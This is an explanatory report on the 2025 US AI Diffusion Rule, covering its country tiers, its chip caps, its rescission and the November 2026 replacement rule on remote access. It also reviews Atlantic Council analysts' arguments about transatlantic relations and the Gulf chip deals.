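# Atlantic Council analysts on the US AI Diffusion Rule

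## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and what became of it?

The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025, limited how much advanced AI computing power most countries could import. Analysts in several Atlantic Council programs wrote about it. The Council is a Washington think tank that has worked on foreign policy and the transatlantic alliance since 1961. The analysts came from its GeoTech Center, which studies how new technology affects relations between states; its GeoEconomics Center, which covers trade, finance and sanctions; and its programs on the Middle East, where several governments want to buy large numbers of AI chips. Under the Council's policy on intellectual independence, each author is solely responsible for an article's analysis and recommendations.

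The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the rule in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. Its official name is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, with "diffusion" meaning the spread of AI around the world. BIS had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China, but the new rule applied to almost every country. It was an interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal effect at once while the public can still comment. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, and until January 15, 2026 for a few of the security requirements. A new administration dropped the rule before the May deadline.

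### A license for the whole world, with exceptions

The rule started with a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips. Anyone who wanted to export one, send it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country would need a BIS license, according to the law firm Covington. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

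BIS defines "advanced" by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's summary, the threshold is a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

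The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers, and a country's group determined which exceptions applied to it. The exceptions were meant to spare Germany, for example, from applying for permission for each order.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. In a January 2025 fact sheet, the White House promised "no restrictions" on chip sales to the 18, but the rule did set some conditions. Buyers there had to certify that they would not train the most advanced models for companies from outside the group, and large orders had to be reported to BIS. A buyer's headquarters mattered as well as its location. A company with its parent in India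 that wanted chips for a site in Germany could not use the exception and had to apply for a license, though Covington notes that BIS would presume approval.

Tier 3 included Macau and the 23 countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. BIS continued to presume denial of export license applications for these destinations. Tier 2 included all countries outside Tiers 1 and 3, such as Switzerland, Israel, India, Saudi Arabia and Yemen.

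### What a Tier 2 country could buy

Chips could reach a Tier 2 country by four main routes, only one of which counted against the country's cap.

| Route | Who could use it | Ceiling | Drew on the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | Any buyer without a Tier 3 headquarters or parent | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s | No |
| Ordinary license | Buyers without validated status | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, about 50,000 H100s | Yes |
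| National validated end user | A company from Tier 1 or Tier 2 that BIS had vetted | About 320,000 advanced chips over two years, per company and country | No |
| Universal validated end user | A company from Tier 1 that BIS had vetted | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one such country | No |

Dividing 790,000,000 by 15,832 gives 49,899 H100 chips. The market research firm TrendForce reports a figure of 49,901 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, and the difference is due to rounding.

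If a Swiss university wants 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, its order is below the small-order line, so it needs no license and doesn't count against Switzerland's cap of 790 million TPP. If a Swiss cloud company without validated status then asks for 30,000, BIS presumes approval, and the order uses about 475 million TPP of the cap. That leaves 315 million, enough for about 19,900 more H100s. A second Swiss company's order for 30,000 would exceed the remaining cap, and BIS's policy is to refuse such orders. But if the Swiss government signs an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones, the cap can double to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 99,800 H100s, which is enough to cover the second order.

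The cap was a running total. Covington describes a cumulative "installed base" for 2025 to 2027, ArentFox Schiff gives the same years, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says that exports would count against the country allocations from January 1, 2025. BIS set no figures for later years because it said security needs and the industry were changing too fast. Some accounts call the cap annual, which would triple it. They may be confusing it with the rule's yearly limit, which applies to small orders.

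BIS set the caps in computing power rather than number of chips, so Switzerland's allowance of 50,000 H100s would have covered only 25,000 chips with twice the H100's TPP. TrendForce cites a warning from CSIS that the caps could in practice shrink as hardware improved.

According to Covington's summary of the license policy, once a Tier 2 country reached its cap, the US would refuse applications from companies based in Tier 2 countries. A company from a Tier 1 country that applied to put chips in a Tier 2 country such as Switzerland would still have a presumption of approval.

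Companies could get chips for a very large data center by becoming validated end users, which BIS approves in advance to receive chips under security conditions. The conditions covered ownership, personnel, supply chains, and the protection of chips and data, which had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strict standard for cloud services. Universal validated status was designed for the big American cloud companies. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out the limits on where holders of this status could put their advanced chips. They had to keep at least 75% in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore place up to 250,000 outside Tier 1, with at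 most 70,000 in a country such as Malaysia. No validated company, universal or otherwise, could train the most advanced models outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission.

That last condition connects the chip controls to the rule's other target, model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Export controls had never covered them. BIS now required a license to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. It would presume denial for recipients from outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could still store and run their own models in most of the world under security conditions. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, which meant the threshold would rise whenever somebody published a stronger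 model.

### The reasons for the caps

In the rule's opening pages, BIS cited assessments by the US intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The risk of misuse explains why the US would keep powerful models and chips from certain governments, but it doesn't alone explain why the rule also capped chip exports to Switzerland.

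Two further arguments supported the rule. The first was about diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes chips to a forbidden one. Chips were reaching China through third countries, a problem that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also puts near the center of the policy, and capping each country's chips would limit how many could be diverted from it. The second was about where the strongest AI would be built. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The White House wrote of not offshoring the technology while having the world's AI run "on American rails". The tiers followed from both arguments. The 18 were places that the White House judged to protect technology well and share US interests. Everybody else could get more chips if individual companies or governments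 accepted American security terms.

The White House said that 50,000 chips would be enough to serve foreign governments, health care providers and local businesses. Neither its fact sheet nor the BIS announcement explains why the number is 50,000 rather than higher or lower.

### A rescission that took eighteen months

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it was rescinding the rule. The announcement came in the same week as the new administration's chip deals in the Gulf. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new regulations, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Allied governments had already made that last complaint. BIS did not dispute the risk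 of diversion, and on the same day it published guidance on how companies could prevent it, along with warnings about Huawei's AI chips and about allowing American chips to be used to train Chinese models.

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement. But an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release, and the release was unclear about what Commerce had done. The web version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said that it had "initiated" one.

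Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look into it. GAO answered a year after the announcement, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of May 12. Commerce had told GAO that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking was complete, and GAO agreed that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". GAO held that the blanket order in 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO could not yet review the planned rescission because it was not a final action.

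For a year and a half, the United States kept a worldwide chip-licensing system in its regulations while not enforcing it. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, checked on August 26, 2026 still contained the 7% and 50% limits for universal validated end users. The pause also left people unsure which older controls it affected. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance that BIS had to issue on May 31, 2026 to say that exporters still needed a license to sell advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. That requirement dated from November 2023.

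BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations on November 19, 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register and took effect. The May 2025 announcement had not removed it. The new rule abolished the worldwide license requirement, and with it the country caps that had governed how BIS would decide on those licenses. BIS added that it had never enforced the old rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the control on model weights is gone, but that BIS kept an exception for moving chips between factories during manufacture and kept its worldwide jurisdiction over chips that foreign plants make with American technology.

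### The law since November 2026

BIS issued the new rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An executive order made "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI. Like its predecessor, the new rule is an interim final rule. It is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

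BIS now requires licenses for selected countries instead of setting a limit for every country. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has returned to the earlier license requirements for countries on the US lists of national security and missile technology concern, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five added countries without a license if the exporter reports the sales. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

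The larger change is to the renting of computing power. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still use one over the internet, in a data center in Malaysia or anywhere else. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center, in any country, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, and operators must add together data centers that they run as a single network. BIS will decide these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next. Data centers that already supplied companies from arms-embargoed countries above the threshold have from November 19 until February 17, 2027, to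 get a license if they want to continue.

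## What did the analysts say about ranking allies and capping their chips?

The Atlantic Council's fullest discussion of the tiers is a passage in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), an issue brief about Europe that Antonio Calcara wrote for the Council's Europe Center. Calcara heads a program on geopolitics and technology at the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels. He argues that the introduction of the AI Diffusion Rule was probably the "lowest point in transatlantic relations regarding AI." The brief came out on April 9, 2026, almost eleven months after BIS said it would rescind the rule, which companies never had to follow. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members are regulators and companies, published the same text with a second author, as Calcara and Meyers (2026).

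Earlier disputes over export controls had also strained relations with Europe. Washington had already pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China high-end lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, over the opposition of ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. It then sought controls on the machines' components, which would have affected the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF. According to Calcara, some European policymakers suspected that this was industrial policy in disguise, because some American toolmakers regularly got export licenses while the Dutch government held ASML to strict controls. Those disputes were about European sales to China, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited the chips that many European countries could buy.

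### NATO members in the second tier

Calcara first objects to the choice of countries in Tier 2. He names Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, which faced stricter licensing than other EU members "despite their vigorous support for many US security initiatives". All six belong to NATO, while Ireland, which does not, was in Tier 1. The European Parliament's briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 restricted member states out of 27, also including Austria, Czechia, Hungary and Romania.

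A loyal ally isn't necessarily good at catching smugglers, though, and the tiers were partly about smuggling. Calcara acknowledges this, writing that the ranking "supposedly" reflected whether a country could stop chips from reaching places like China or Russia. But he doesn't compare Polish enforcement with, say, Italian enforcement, so his brief doesn't show that BIS misjudged Poland on that test.

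European officials couldn't check the ranking either. When members of the European Parliament's trade committee asked why the rule treated EU countries differently, a Commission representative answered that the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice", even though the Commission had asked, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*. Poland's government also tried to find out why the country was in Tier 2 and never got a clear answer, according to Brussels Report's commentary *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*.

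### Frankfurt and Warsaw

He also complains that the tiers divided the EU's single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move among the 27 members as they would within one country.

A German cloud company with data centers in Frankfurt and Warsaw might want 5,000 H100s for each. It could use the Tier 1 exception to get the Frankfurt chips without a license, but it would have to apply to BIS for the Warsaw chips, and BIS would presume approval. Moving 2,000 of the Frankfurt chips to Warsaw later would also require US permission, because 2,000 is above the limit for small orders.

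A Polish competitor with the same two sites would need a license even for Frankfurt because its headquarters are in Tier 2. If Poland used up its cap, BIS would refuse the Polish company's application for Warsaw but still presume approval for the German company's.

The largest companies could have avoided individual licenses by becoming universal validated end users, but the 7% limit would then have allowed a German company with 100,000 chips to place only 7,000 in Poland. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) expected the rule to make it harder for Tier 1 companies to build data centers in Tier 2 countries and thought that unequal access could cause tensions within the European Union.

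Calcara attributes the single-market objection to EU leaders, citing a written answer that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave Parliament on March 25, 2025. Members of Parliament had already put the objection to the Commission for a debate on February 11, saying that the American decision divided member states into tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. On the day BIS issued the rule, Virkkunen and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had said in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that they were concerned about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that it was in America's own economic and security interest for the EU to buy chips without limits.

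Calcara describes the fear as one of "precluding the free movement of goods" and services, which is too strong for what the rule did. The rule required a license to ship chips from Frankfurt to Warsaw, and BIS would normally have granted one to a German company. The effect on services was smaller still. The caps counted chips by location, so a Warsaw start-up could still have rented computing power in Frankfurt for ordinary work. It couldn't have hired a German data center to train one of the most advanced models, because buyers in Tier 1 had to promise not to do that for companies from outside Tier 1. That is a real barrier inside a single market, but in early 2025 it would have affected few companies, if any.

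### How much would it have hurt?

The cap would probably not affect Poland much in the short run. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digitalization, said that his country would use less than 10% of its limit in 2025, or fewer than 5,000 chips under a cap of about 50,000 H100s, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). He said the limit would not halt Polish AI development that year or the next. He objected to the long-term uncertainty because he considered the American decisions arbitrary and detached from established trade rules.

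That uncertainty mattered because the EU was planning to expand its AI computing power. Calcara puts Europe's share of the world total at just 4%, and the Commission wants to raise it with "AI factories", sites where start-ups can use supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories" that will probably depend on American-designed chips. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. Five of the nine supercomputers that the EU had set up jointly with member states were in restricted countries. Euronews (2025) cited reports that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, in 2024. That is almost ten times what Poland could have imported under its cap through the end of 2027.

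Calcara's case is stronger on status and predictability than on supply, because he doesn't estimate how many chips Europeans would have gone without.

### The complaint that outlived the tiers

Calcara's third complaint is that Washington made AI security policy with little input from its allies. Most of his evidence is about the lack of prior consultation on two of Biden's industrial laws, the Chips and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, which were meant to draw foreign manufacturers to the United States. The Commission official's admission that nobody had explained the list is better evidence for the Diffusion Rule itself.

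He calls limited engagement with allies a "consistent theme" of the Biden and Trump administrations, but he thinks Trump's has gone further, treating allies more as "export destinations" than as partners with interests of their own. He notes that BIS justified the rescission by the burden on American companies "without emphasizing the rule's implications for transatlantic relations". This is a little unfair, because BIS did mention damaged relations with dozens of countries in its announcement, and the Commission publicly welcomed that part. But BIS did not promise those countries any say in what came next.

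Events after the rescission fit his description fairly well. In July 2025 the Commission announced plans to buy €40 billion of American AI chips as part of a trade deal with Trump, according to Akin's *EU Pledges to Buy €40 Billion of US AI Chips* (2025). Six months earlier, Washington had been rationing the same chips to most of the EU. In the autumn Trump said Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips would be only for American companies. If taken literally, that would have left Germany worse off than under the Diffusion Rule.

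Europe also got caught in a dispute between the US and China. In September 2025 the US extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms already on its blacklist. China responded by limiting rare earth exports, which affected European buyers too. The two governments suspended both measures after Trump met Xi Jinping in October. Calcara reports that European leaders now worry that any part of US policy could change in a deal with China.

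In June 2026, two months after the brief appeared, Washington required Anthropic, an American AI company, to block foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction within weeks, but IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* describes members of the European Parliament questioning Europe's reliance on such systems at a hearing on July 14. Virkkunen responded that Europe is "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (China Daily, 2026). She and Šefčovič had used nearly the same words about the Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

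However, the ranking of EU members against each other has not come back. BIS's replacement rule singles out five countries for diversion risk, and none of them is in the EU. Germany and Poland both still depend on decisions made in Washington.

### India, and the silence about the caps

Calcara says almost nothing about the caps. He mentions "allocation limits" but doesn't give a number or ask whether it was too low. Other Council writers don't seem to have done much separate analysis of the caps while the rule was pending. The Atlantic Council's online lists of its AI work for February and March 2025 have no titles about the rule. The closest February entry is a notice that a newspaper had cited testimony by Hanna Dohmen, a nonresident fellow, on whether export controls were slowing China's AI.

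*India's path to AI autonomy* (2025) never mentions the rule, the tiers or export controls, although the GeoTech Center published it in March, two months after BIS put India in Tier 2. India was among the largest countries in that tier. In the brief, Mohamed Elbashir, a GeoTech fellow who also works for Meta, and Kishore Balaji Desikachari of IBM describe a strategy based on open-source AI. Their main example is Bhashini, a government project that builds freely available language models for India's 22 official languages. They also list Indian companies, such as the retailer Flipkart, that use Meta's Llama models.

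The Diffusion Rule would have affected the two halves of that strategy differently. It exempted open-weight models, so Indian developers could have kept downloading Llama. But they would still have needed chips to run and adapt it, and India, with roughly 160 times Switzerland's population, had the same basic cap. Elbashir and Desikachari name "advanced AI compute infrastructure" among India's challenges, but don't say where the chips would come from or whether Washington might limit them.

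Trisha Ray's *Sovereign remedies*, another GeoTech brief, came out on April 3, 2025, six weeks before the rule's compliance date. It is about "sovereign AI", the attempt by governments to have AI that follows their own laws and values, is secure, and benefits their own economies. Ray says countries can use foreign partners for this, and she counts computing power, mainly GPUs (the type of chip that the rule controlled), among the large investments it takes. She lists energy, water, and public trust in government and industry as things that could hold countries back. She doesn't list an American limit on chip sales, though the US had already adopted one for most of the world. Neither brief defends or attacks the caps, and the omission isn't evidence of a position on them.

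### The case for ranking countries

The best argument for tiers starts with a point Calcara accepts, that Chinese companies have been getting advanced chips through third countries. If the US controls only direct sales to China, a smuggler can set up a company in a friendly country and order from there. Even a sincere ally may have too few inspectors to notice. A cap limits how many chips can be diverted this way, even if nobody catches the smugglers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the Diffusion Rule as a way to close such "national loopholes", but warns that enforcing the rule would be harder than writing it.

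Calcara concedes that US controls inevitably have to expand to cover allies to prevent circumvention, and that the EU should recognize American concerns that some member states are less willing than others to share the work of monitoring. The single market makes the problem worse, because a chip that arrives legally in Germany can travel to any other member state without a customs check.

It is less clear that the tiers measured enforcement. Calcara lists the Netherlands, Spain, Germany and Lithuania among the EU countries that have adopted their own control lists for sensitive technologies such as semiconductors, yet Lithuania was in Tier 2 while the other three were in Tier 1. Adopting a control list doesn't prove that a country enforces it, but it should count in the country's favor in a ranking based on export controls.

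Even supporters of tiers thought BIS had put some countries in the wrong tier. Shortly before the rescission, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, argued that the best replacement would still be some form of country tiers, with more action against smuggling and better treatment for major partners such as India, Israel and Poland. That would answer Calcara's first complaint, at least for Poland, but do little for his second. Even with Poland in Tier 1, the single market would still have been divided, with 16 member states outside that tier.

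The other defense is that Tier 2 countries could raise their limits. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) described ways to get more chips to Polish readers at the time, such as a doubled cap or validated status for trusted companies. Calcara mentions none of these, and they weaken any claim that the rule would have left Poland short of chips. Poland also expected to use less than a tenth of its limit.

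But those options depended on separate arrangements between Washington and individual governments or companies. Calcara cites the Commission's warning that outside powers can pressure single member states more easily when the EU doesn't take a common position. Offering more chips to any government that adopted American export policy is a fair example of that pressure. Ranking the EU as a single destination would have avoided this and put Germany and Poland under the same rules. But Washington would then have had to trust the EU's weakest enforcer as much as it trusted Germany.

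## How did they read the rescission and the Gulf chip deals?

On May 13, 2025, the day BIS announced the rescission, Atlantic Council president and chief executive Frederick Kempe wrote about Donald Trump's Gulf tour in his column for the council. He called the rescission "major news that's flying under the radar". Trump had just lifted sanctions on Syria's leadership and agreed to a $142 billion arms package for Saudi Arabia, but Kempe thought Gulf governments would judge the trip by whether Washington would let them buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

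### Kempe's bargain

Much of the column is reporting. Kempe had talked to senior Middle Eastern officials who helped plan the trip, and he thought its overwhelming focus was on deals. He cites a New York Times report that the administration might send hundreds of thousands of chips to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had cut its links with Chinese partners to work with American ones. The newspaper also described a split between officials who wanted to extend America's trade and technology lead and security officials who feared the chips would leak to China. In Saudi Arabia, the new state-owned AI company Humain planned to use several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

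Kempe then sets out the Emirati and Saudi argument that Washington should lift its restrictions on the two countries if they side with the United States and restrict their advanced technology ties with China. He writes that this argument "seems to be winning out", but he doesn't say it is right. He also doesn't say which Chinese ties the Gulf states would have to give up, or how anyone would check that they had.

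American officials had long debated whether to block China from getting advanced chips or just try to stay one or two generations ahead. "That debate has been settled," Kempe writes, because China will find a way around US restrictions, as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had shown most visibly. He concludes that the United States can stay ahead only through new investments and partnerships. His argument justifies the Gulf deals by America's need for partners, a reason missing from the Emiratis' and Saudis' own case that they had earned the chips.

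### Pelayo expects hedging

A week later Joze Pelayo, who manages work on China and the Middle East at the Council's Scowcroft Middle East Security Initiative, also welcomed the turn to the Gulf, writing that Trump's focus on the region "should be commended" (Atlantic Council, 2025). He thought Washington was right to respond to competition from China, whose companies Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba Cloud had been expanding quickly in the Gulf, including in 5G networks and AI surveillance systems.

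But Pelayo expected Gulf leaders to "continue hedging to get the best deals from both countries". That is a problem for Kempe's bargain, in which the Gulf states get chips because they have chosen a side. If Pelayo is right, they will take the chips and keep much of their Chinese technology. Pelayo himself doesn't mention chips or the Diffusion Rule.

A narrower bargain could still work, in which G42 stayed clear of Chinese partners while the UAE went on using Huawei's networks and selling China oil. Its success would depend on the conditions attached to the chips, which nobody outside the negotiations knew in mid-2025. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis in the law and national security journal Just Security, lists the open questions, such as who could use the data centers remotely and how the US could punish violations.

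The same analysis suggests that Washington could have asked for a lot, because China couldn't replace Nvidia at the scale the Gulf states wanted. The UAE alone was reportedly going to get 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, was expected to make about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2025, probably too few even for Chinese customers. Huawei's first announced AI chip deployment abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. These figures weaken the argument, made by supporters of the deals, that China would sell AI chips to the Gulf if America didn't. The Gulf states could still hedge with Chinese phone networks and cloud services.

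### Did DeepSeek settle the debate?

Three months before Kempe's column, Hanna Dohmen, a Georgetown University researcher and nonresident fellow at the Council's Global China Hub, gave a much more cautious answer to a commission that advises Congress on China. Dohmen (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said it was "too soon to judge" whether export controls would slow Chinese AI. She spoke only for herself and left out the Diffusion Rule, which companies did not yet have to follow.

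Dohmen pointed out that some of China's best models still depended on American chips, citing DeepSeek's technical report. Chinese companies had bought some of these chips legally because they fell below the control thresholds, stockpiled others before the controls began, and smuggled in the rest. She expected the stockpiles to last a few more years, after which the controls would start to constrain Chinese companies. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how China would do once it ran short of American chips.

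She still took DeepSeek seriously. Its engineers had trained an advanced reasoning model on limited hardware by improving their training methods and how chips communicate, and she said more work like that could undermine the controls. The controls were also helping Chinese chipmakers by sending them customers who had preferred foreign products. She also doubted that the controls would slow China's military much, because most weapons use older chips that the US doesn't restrict, and AI for detecting threats in images needs less computing power than a large language model.

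Dohmen and Kempe agree that the United States can't stop China's progress and has to keep innovating, but they differ on what this means for export controls. Dohmen says controls were only ever meant to delay China and give American companies time to reach the next breakthrough. That fits the second position in Kempe's debate, staying a generation or two ahead. A lead depends on how fast both countries move, so there could still be good reasons to ration chips even if DeepSeek proved that a complete block was impossible. The investments Dohmen recommended were also different. They were in basic research, training and manufacturing in the United States, rather than data centers in Abu Dhabi.

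In April 2026, with another year of evidence, Calcara still found the effect of the controls hard to assess. He thinks it is impossible to know how Chinese technology would have developed without them. Critics can point to DeepSeek and to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with a 7-nanometer chip that SMIC made without the most advanced Dutch machines. Dohmen had noted that the share of usable chips from China's 7-nanometer production was far below industry standards.

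Both sides of the debate over export controls can cite smuggling as evidence. Calcara says that wider controls are harder to enforce and more rewarding to evade, but he also reports the opposing view that China advanced because enforcement was lax. BIS mostly approves exports one customer at a time and responds to violations after they happen, with little capacity to anticipate them, so hiring more inspectors might help more than cutting rules. Smuggling is a particular problem for Kempe's position, because he wanted many more chips sold to third countries, and chips reach China through third countries. Calcara warns that deploying American AI abroad could lead to diverted chips, exposed model weights and unauthorized access through intermediaries.

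In January 2025, Jeremy Mark, a nonresident senior fellow at the Council's GeoEconomics Center, told Nover in *Biden has one week left* that cutting China off further risked a "serious trade conflict", since China supplies rare earth metals to chipmakers. He also said it wasn't clear how much the latest measures came from a White House decision to hand Trump a "fait accompli".

Mark was right about how China might retaliate. China's rare earth limits of autumn 2025 followed a different American measure, but they caused the kind of conflict he had described. Calcara also links rare earths to Washington's decision in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to be weak enough for export. The risk of retaliation is a better argument for restraint than DeepSeek is, because it holds even if the controls work.

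The US government hasn't treated the debate as settled either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would deny sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. Calcara puts the H200's total processing performance at about six times the H20's. On November 19, 2026, BIS tightened another route to American chips by restricting Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. The next day, Arab News published *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

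### Six months for the first large licenses

Kempe presented the rescission as a big change for the Gulf. The May 2025 announcement did remove the Diffusion Rule's basic cap of about 50,000 H100s, which was far too low for what Trump's hosts were planning. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses before the rule existed, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that those older requirements still covered every sale of advanced chips to the two countries.

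The US was slow to approve chip exports to the UAE. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the country to deliver on its investment pledges first. The State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology there, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China. G42 reportedly still had ties to Huawei, although Kempe had described it as having cut its Chinese links.

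When Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House in November 2025, the Atlantic Council collected its experts' comments in *Digging into the details of the US-Saudi deals*. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior director of its technology programs who had advised the Biden White House on AI, noted that Trump had lifted the Diffusion Rule but that Washington still had the final say on exports of the most advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. She thought this was "likely due to fears related to ties with China". The two governments had announced an AI memorandum but gave few details. She took it to mean that a package of chips would probably be approved, and said security officials would be watching what it required to keep the chips away from China.

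Two of her colleagues raised China when discussing the military deals. Tressa Guenov mentioned reported warnings from US intelligence that China might get access to the F-35 fighters Trump had agreed to sell. Daniel Shapiro, a former US ambassador to Israel, recalled that Biden's officials had discussed a treaty restricting Saudi military cooperation with China. Trump had not announced whether the Saudis were making any security commitments in return for his support. None of the three described the Saudi government as having chosen a side, which is closer to Pelayo's prediction than to the bargain in Kempe's column.

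DeBlanc-Knowles was right about the chips. On November 19, the day after the crown prince met Trump, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized sales to G42 and Humain on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, puts the limit at 35,000 Blackwell chips for each company. Just Security notes that the UAE's national security adviser had earlier bought a $500 million stake in a crypto company started by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, though it doesn't establish a connection to the chip sales.

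Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. According to Semafor, Humain hoped to deploy up to 600,000 over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, G42's allowance of 35,000 was about 7% of what it needed for Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster it is building with American companies.

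Even that modest approval would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap. A shipment of 35,000 chips would exceed the cap if each chip had more than about 1.4 times the computing power of an H100, and a Blackwell has more than twice the power of an H100. G42 and Humain could have exceeded the cap only if they or their governments had accepted the rule's security terms. The November 2025 deals also had security terms, but Commerce didn't publish them, and the Middle East Institute asked it to.

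### Where the chips stand now

G42 had received only a "first batch" by early July 2026, and nobody published how many chips it contained. Humain received at least some Blackwells in December 2025. During a war in the region, Iranian drones and missiles also hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

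On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a group of countries with favorable export treatment that includes NATO allies. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military support for the United States and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers. Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access for the Emirati government and G42.

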